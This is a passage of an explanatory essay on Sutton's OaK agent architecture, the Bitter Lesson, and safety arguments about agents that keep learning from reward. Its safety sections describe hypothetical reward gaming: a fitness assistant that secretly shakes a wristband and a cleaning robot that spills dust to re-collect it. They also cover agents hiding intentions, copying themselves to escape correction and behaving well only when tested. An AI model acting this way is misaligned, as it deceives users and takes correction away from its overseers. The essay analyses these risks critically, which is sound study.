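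Another of Sutton's reservations, which he gave Sequoia's hosts, is that the rules are given in mathematics, as they are in Go. Lean determines exactly what follows from each step, so a system can search for a proof without first learning how its world works. A chemist or a cleaning robot has no program that predicts exactly what each action will do. The proofs therefore aren't evidence against his complaint that AI rarely learns a model of an unfamiliar world and then plans with it, although systems such as MuZero and Dreamer are partial counterexamples.

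He may be underrating what remains difficult when the rules are given. The rules of logic determine which steps are valid, but nearly all of the endless valid steps at any point are useless. To prove something as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, a system has to choose intermediate results worth proving. Choosing them is close to what OaK is supposed to do when it sets itself subtasks, and the models learned to do it from general training.

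Sutton's account fits these systems best on selective retention. A model's weights don't change when it finds a proof. People publish the result, and a later model may learn from it in training. The cycle of discovery is now fast, but it still requires people and another training run.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and language models

Sutton's confidence that progress requires something other than imitation comes from his reading of AI's history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew on four fields:

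- In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, with learning from self-play as well as search.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
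- In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced methods that looked for edges and other shapes chosen by people.

In each field, building in human knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers. Later it stopped helping and got in the way, and the breakthrough came from search and learning on a much larger scale. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available to them won't change, so a method that can use a thousand times more computation will eventually overtake one that can't.

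The essay favors methods that improve with more computation, and these need not be simple. Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that "you need fancy algorithms", as long as they improve in this way. He also said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, but that in practice the people who valued existing knowledge tended to neglect learning. The historical evidence has exceptions. The essay itself says that modern vision networks kept convolution, a built-in assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

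In Sutton's view, language models confirm the bitter lesson because a general method absorbed an enormous amount of text and improved as developers added computation, but they also violate it because that text is human knowledge. He expects their dependence on text to hold them back eventually, because the internet is finite and the world is much bigger, and he doesn't think synthetic data will solve this.

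In slides for the machine learning conference ICLR, Rogers (2026) raises the same difficulty by asking whose knowledge a language model contains. She distinguishes a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods based on human knowledge have historically lost to methods based on computation. A language model is an odd case under the soft reading because it learned from text written by millions of people, even though nobody wrote rules of grammar into it.

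The results of 2026 complicate Sutton's prediction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not on the internet for a model to copy. Reinforcement learning lets developers keep improving models after the text runs out, at least where a computer can check the answers. This fits the essay's recommendation, since it replaces human examples with search and learning. Developers have therefore partly overcome the limit Sutton described for language models, using methods from the field he helped to found.

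### Does OaK build in too much?

A serious objection to Sutton's architecture comes from his own essay. Just after he presented OaK in August 2025, the podcast TalkRL recorded several researchers discussing it. One of them, Jake Beck, found it odd that Sutton spent so long warning against built-in structure and then proposed so much of it. Beck thinks a system can learn to plan, and even learn how to learn, if it has a memory, enough computation for the task, and training on many different tasks. He argued that language models show this approach works, and that researchers could apply it to reinforcement learning without starting from text.

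Alex Goldie agreed. Goldie said that most breakthroughs of the previous decade came from reducing structure and using more data, so an agent trained to perform well should develop planning and skills if it needs them. Handmade rules like OaK's might only limit how good the agent can become. Goldie didn't dispute that planning and skills matter, and said that Sutton would "never ever be wrong" about the need to learn from experience.

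Sutton doesn't seem to have answered Beck and Goldie directly, but the essay contains a reply. It says designers should "build in only the meta-methods", meaning methods for finding and capturing the world's complexity. Ideas about space, objects or symmetry belong to the world, so an agent should discover them. By this test, OaK can contain a procedure for turning any feature into a subtask, because the procedure isn't specific to docks, corridors or anything else. Cornelius Braun, another researcher in the TalkRL discussion, recalled that Sutton didn't mind people building in assumptions but thought they shouldn't be proud of it.

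This is a good defense of OaK's planning, since search is one of the two methods the essay recommends and somebody has to write a search procedure. It is a weaker defense of the rule that each feature produces a subtask, each subtask an option, and each option a part of the model. At MIT, Sutton justified self-posed problems as "an insight into what our mental life is like". OaK's sequence may be right, but his essay warns that designs based on researchers' ideas about their own thinking eventually fail.

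Beck also pointed out that systems usually learn how to learn by practicing on many tasks before release, so the meta-learning Sutton is enthusiastic about would mean more of the design-time training he wants to get away from. Goldie similarly noted that a newborn squirrel doesn't start as a random network, because evolution has already shaped how it learns. IDBD is a partial answer, since it adjusts its step sizes from a single stream of experience without having to stop. But Javed expects to train a large network from scratch before it has useful step sizes, which would look a lot like the long training phase Beck described.

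Since 2025, the evidence has shifted in favor of Beck and Goldie's view in areas where success is easy to check. A proof as long as the one Alpöge released must consist of many smaller results, and a language model helped find them without OaK's subtasks and option models, although the software around the model may have helped organize the work. It is therefore hard to argue that long-range planning always needs a dedicated process inside the agent.

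General training has done less well when the agent has to find out how an unfamiliar environment works. The database in *Continual Learning Bench* is a small environment with hidden rules, and agents there often failed to revise a wrong belief after feedback. OaK is meant to do well in such environments because every prediction in its model would keep changing with experience. Comparing an OaK agent there with a general network that has memory, and giving both the same experience and computation, would test Sutton's structure much better than mathematics can.

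## Safety arguments about agents that keep learning from reward

An agent that never stops learning can correct its own mistakes, but it can also pick up habits that nobody checked for before release. No complete OaK agent exists, so nobody has run a safety experiment on one. The debate so far consists of arguments about agents of this general kind.

### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

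In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) optimistically predict that agents will surpass people by learning mostly from experience, over long lifetimes and with learned models of the world.

Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers. Silver and Sutton object that raters judge an answer before seeing its effects, such as a cake recipe before anyone has tasted the cake, so the agent can't discover good answers that the raters would underrate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure the effects of an action, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or whether somebody enjoyed the cake.

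No single signal covers everything a user might want, so they suggest using a neural network to combine signals into one reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to maximize this reward, and the user's feedback is used to adjust the network so that the user stays satisfied. A little human feedback could therefore guide a lot of learning.

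The essay names three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or society changes, and can change its behavior when it notices that it is upsetting people. People can also correct a bad reward gradually. For example, they would change the reward of an agent told to make paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. Finally, the need for physical experience may slow down AI that improves itself, because experiments such as drug trials take time.

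The first benefit depends partly on the second. An agent can learn that somebody is upset and still have no reason to stop, unless its reward falls when people are upset. The third is weak for OaK in particular, because planning is meant to replace some real experience. Sutton also expects people to copy trained robots, and a thousand copies could gather a thousand days of experience in one day.

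Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this kind of learning will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that don't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret. Even with an adjustable reward, they write, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment", meaning the agent may not pursue exactly what people intend.

### Byrnes's reply

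Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents. Byrnes works full-time on how to align such agents, and he thinks the essay's proposal would fail. His argument is roughly this:

1. An agent of this kind gets its motives from its reward, so it will care about people only if something in the reward makes it care.
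2. Every reward the proposal could produce would sometimes pay more for behavior that people don't want.
3. The agent chooses plans with its learned value function, which can also depart from the reward in new situations.
4. Engineers currently fix such faults by turning the agent off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again.
5. A sufficiently good planner will foresee this and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere.
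6. Conclusion: beyond some level of ability, the agent will harm people whenever this serves its goals, and people will no longer be able to correct it.

The first premise is most convincing for an agent that learns from scratch. Byrnes accepts that a language model's kindness is some evidence of how it will behave, because the model picked up its habits from human text. An agent that starts from such a model might keep some of those habits, and Javed does not object to training before release.

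Continual learning weakens the third premise, because the agent corrects its value function after every prediction error. But the correction comes too late if the agent's first mistake is irreversible, such as carrying out a plan to change its own reward.

The fifth premise concerns agents far more capable than any Oak Lab could build soon. Byrnes expects researchers like Silver and Sutton to produce impressive, profitable systems for quite a while before the danger appears. Good behavior from early OaK agents would therefore fit both his view and theirs. Failed attempts at deception would be more informative, but he fears that developers would train that behavior away and assume they had solved the problem.

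### A fitness assistant that cheats

The essay's fitness example shows how an agent can satisfy a reward in an unintended way. Suppose the assistant controls a household robot, and its daily reward is

reward = steps ÷ 1,000 + hours of sleep

as measured by the user's wristband. With good coaching, the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for 7 hours, which gives a reward of 15. Byrnes points out that the assistant could attach the tracker to a paint shaker instead. At three shakes a second for ten hours, the wristband would count 108,000 steps and the reward would be 115.

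An obvious repair is to add the user's own rating, from 0 to 10, multiplied by 20.

| What the assistant does | Reward without rating | User's rating | Reward with rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user | 15 | 8 | 175 |
| Shakes the wristband, and the user finds out | 115 | 0 | 115 |
| Shakes the wristband in secret | 115 | 8 | 275 |

Open cheating is now worse than coaching, but secret cheating is better than both. Giving the rating more weight wouldn't change this, because the user gives the same rating in the first and third rows.

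In Silver and Sutton's main proposal, the rating changes the formula instead of adding to it. If the user found the paint shaker and complained, the network might stop rewarding steps, and the assistant would lose its reason to cheat. This should work if the assistant can't foresee the complaint, but an assistant that can would expect to lose 100 points a day if the user found the shaker, so it would have a reason to hide it.

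Byrnes objects more broadly that adjusting the formula only selects among possible rewards, which doesn't help if an agent could game all of them. He calls that choice a "100-dimensional snake pit". To support his claim, he gives examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he can't find a way to game. This doesn't prove that every reward can be gamed, and he thinks a safe one probably exists. But the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to build such an agent, and the essay offers only a sketch.

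Another possible fix is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would give the assistant less reason to seize resources or deceive people for years, but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind have studied a technique called MONA, which aims to prevent effective long-term strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting for truly general AI, so here he agrees with Silver and Sutton about what such AI requires.

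### Answers from Silver and Sutton

Silver had discussed the problem on DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He imagined a system with the overall goal of human well-being, which would change course as soon as its paperclips began to cause distress. He said he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. His suggestion works only if the signals of distress are accurate, and an agent rewarded for reducing those signals could suppress them instead of relieving the distress.

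Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes responded. Two months later, Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) still described reward gaming as a serious unsolved problem for the next kind of AI, partly because engineers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language.

This gives Silver and Sutton a possible answer, since their reward network could include a language model that reads instructions and evaluates the agent's behavior as a whole. That model would probably detect a wristband on a paint shaker. Byrnes expects that putting a learning system inside the reward would change how the agent cheats but not stop it. The agent would then gain by fooling the model, so the outcome would depend on whether the model could still catch the cheating as the agent improved.

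In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether AIs are really threatening us, given that "they don't even exist yet". This is a poor answer to an argument about algorithms. In his own essay, Sutton predicts future agents' abilities from how they will learn, and Byrnes uses the same method to predict what they will want.

### What OaK's subtasks add

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how the subtasks an agent creates for itself affect safety. Some consequences can be inferred from the 2022 formula for reward-respecting subtasks, but no experiment has tested them.

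The formula includes the main reward, so a flaw in that reward carries over into every subtask. Suppose the cleaning robot is rewarded for the dust it picks up. It could earn more by emptying its bin onto the floor and cleaning up the same dust again. The feature "dust nearby" would rank high, because reward usually follows it. The robot would set itself the subtask of being near dust, learn an option that tips out the bin, and learn a model of where that option leads. It would then plan with that model and be able to reuse a trick it had discovered once by accident.

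The same property helps when the reward is sound. If the reward includes a penalty of 3 for bumping into a person, the robot's options will tend to avoid people. The bonus for the chosen feature weakens this protection, because with a bonus of 4, the best solution to a subtask might include a collision. The planner should normally reject that option, since the option's model predicts the penalty and the main task has no bonus. The risk is greater if the robot tries out its options for practice.

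Subtasks could also slow down the correction of a bad reward. Suppose tipping out the bin used to bring 10 points and the owner changes this to −10. If the robot updates the option's predicted reward once per use, with a step size of 0.1, the prediction stays positive until the robot has tipped out the bin seven more times. With a step size of 0.001, the robot has to tip it out 693 more times. Oak Lab wants tiny step sizes to protect old knowledge, but they would also preserve this outdated prediction unless the agent learned to raise them quickly.

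An OaK agent might be easier to inspect in one respect, because it would keep a list of subtasks and a prediction of where each option ends, and an engineer could search these for anything suspicious. But the agent would create the features that the subtasks are based on, and thousands of unnamed features could be very hard to check.

### Testing an agent that will change

Suppose a manufacturer tests the cleaning robot around visitors 3,000 times and it never hits anyone. If the trials are independent, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the chance of a collision is below about 1 in 1,000. This bound applies only to the weights the robot had during the test, in situations like those tested. A robot that learns every ten minutes updates its weights more than 50,000 times a year. If the manufacturer sells a thousand of these robots, their weights will soon differ from one another and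 from the weights that were tested.

Forgetting makes this worse, because a robot that spends a month in an empty building might lose what it learned about people, just as training in one corridor can worsen its estimates for another. It could then fail the first time somebody walks in, even though it passed that test before release.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that open-ended autonomous learning will bring a further set of severe alignment problems. One reason to expect this is that an agent that keeps forming concepts and options will eventually have choices it didn't have when people tested it. For example, if people test a robot before it learns to open its dust bin, they can't observe what it would do with the dust.

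The manufacturer could also test the learning process by giving many copies different simulated experiences and checking how each turns out, though Sutton's big world hypothesis is a reason not to rely on such simulations. Testing could also continue after release. Cursor already produces a new version of Composer about every five hours and checks each one before users get it. An agent that learns at every moment has no separate versions, but its developer could regularly test a frozen copy and restore the last good one after a failure. If agents are trained separately, somebody would have to test each one this way. A very capable agent might also behave well only during tests.

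A language model with frozen weights can still behave differently from the model its developers tested if it reads its own notes. But its developers can rerun an old test on the same weights, which they can't do with an agent that has overwritten its weights. Research on how to test whether agents stay safe as they learn has barely started. *Continual Learning Bench* and *Continual Learning Exam*, both from 2026, measure whether agents get better at their tasks, not whether they remain safe.

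### Sutton on control and succession

Sutton worries less about AI escaping human control than about people who want to control AI. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* reports that he sees calls for a pause, safety requirements and limits on computing power as fear-driven attempts at centralized control. He compared them to speech restrictions and tariffs. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that the fear of AI was exaggerated and that groups and individuals who benefit from it were stirring it up, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends "decentralized cooperation" instead of centralized control, for AIs as well as people.

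Whether a fitness assistant would cheat doesn't depend on the motives of people who support AI regulation, though some of them may well benefit from it. Byrnes mainly asks for a technical plan, including a reward function that others can examine, and a decentralized world would also need such a plan.

Sutton also questions whether people should keep control permanently. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, describes a 2023 discussion in which he argued that giving advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he gave four reasons why power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by it:

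1. No government or organization can decide for all of humanity how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton described this as a step in the history of the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to intelligent beings that others design. He said people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He also admitted that some possible outcomes are bad.

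Dwarkesh Patel accepted all four steps but still disagreed with Sutton about what to do. Patel said that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though Nazis were human. He compared building AI to raising children, whom parents can teach to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone accepts. Patel doubted it, but said that parents can still give their children a good education.

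Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", but this fits poorly with the rest of his position. People can't refuse succession if it is inevitable, and they need some control over the systems they build to have a real choice.

Byrnes says Sutton reasons as if the only options were to build superintelligence as fast as possible or to prevent it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. Byrnes calls this a false dichotomy, because people could also try to build superintelligence that cares about them. He compares humanity's position to that of Native Americans when Europeans arrived. The Europeans would have benefited from trading with them, but benefited more from killing or enslaving them and taking their property. Byrnes doesn't think Sutton wants humans to die out, and Sutton has denied arguing for human extinction.

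In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects the idea of replacing humans, though he doesn't name Sutton. He says that most people in the field consider human control essential. That position is close to the opposite of Sutton's view that people should accept the limits of their influence and concentrate on their own lives and families.

### Oak Lab's safety policy

Oak Lab doesn't appear to have published a safety policy as of early December 2026. BetaKit described the company's website without mentioning one, and neither founder brought one up on Sequoia Capital's podcast. When Alfred Lin asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right, Sutton answered, "I don't think that's true at all", and predicted a more exciting world for them.

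The founders want to build a mind that keeps its knowledge coherent. That would help with some failures, such as forgetting how to behave around people, but it wouldn't fix a bad reward. The robot that tips out its bin could have a coherent model of the building. Oak Lab is small and has no product, so it may not need a detailed policy yet. But before it releases agents that learn separately, it will have to decide who can change an agent's reward and when somebody should stop the agent or restore an earlier copy.
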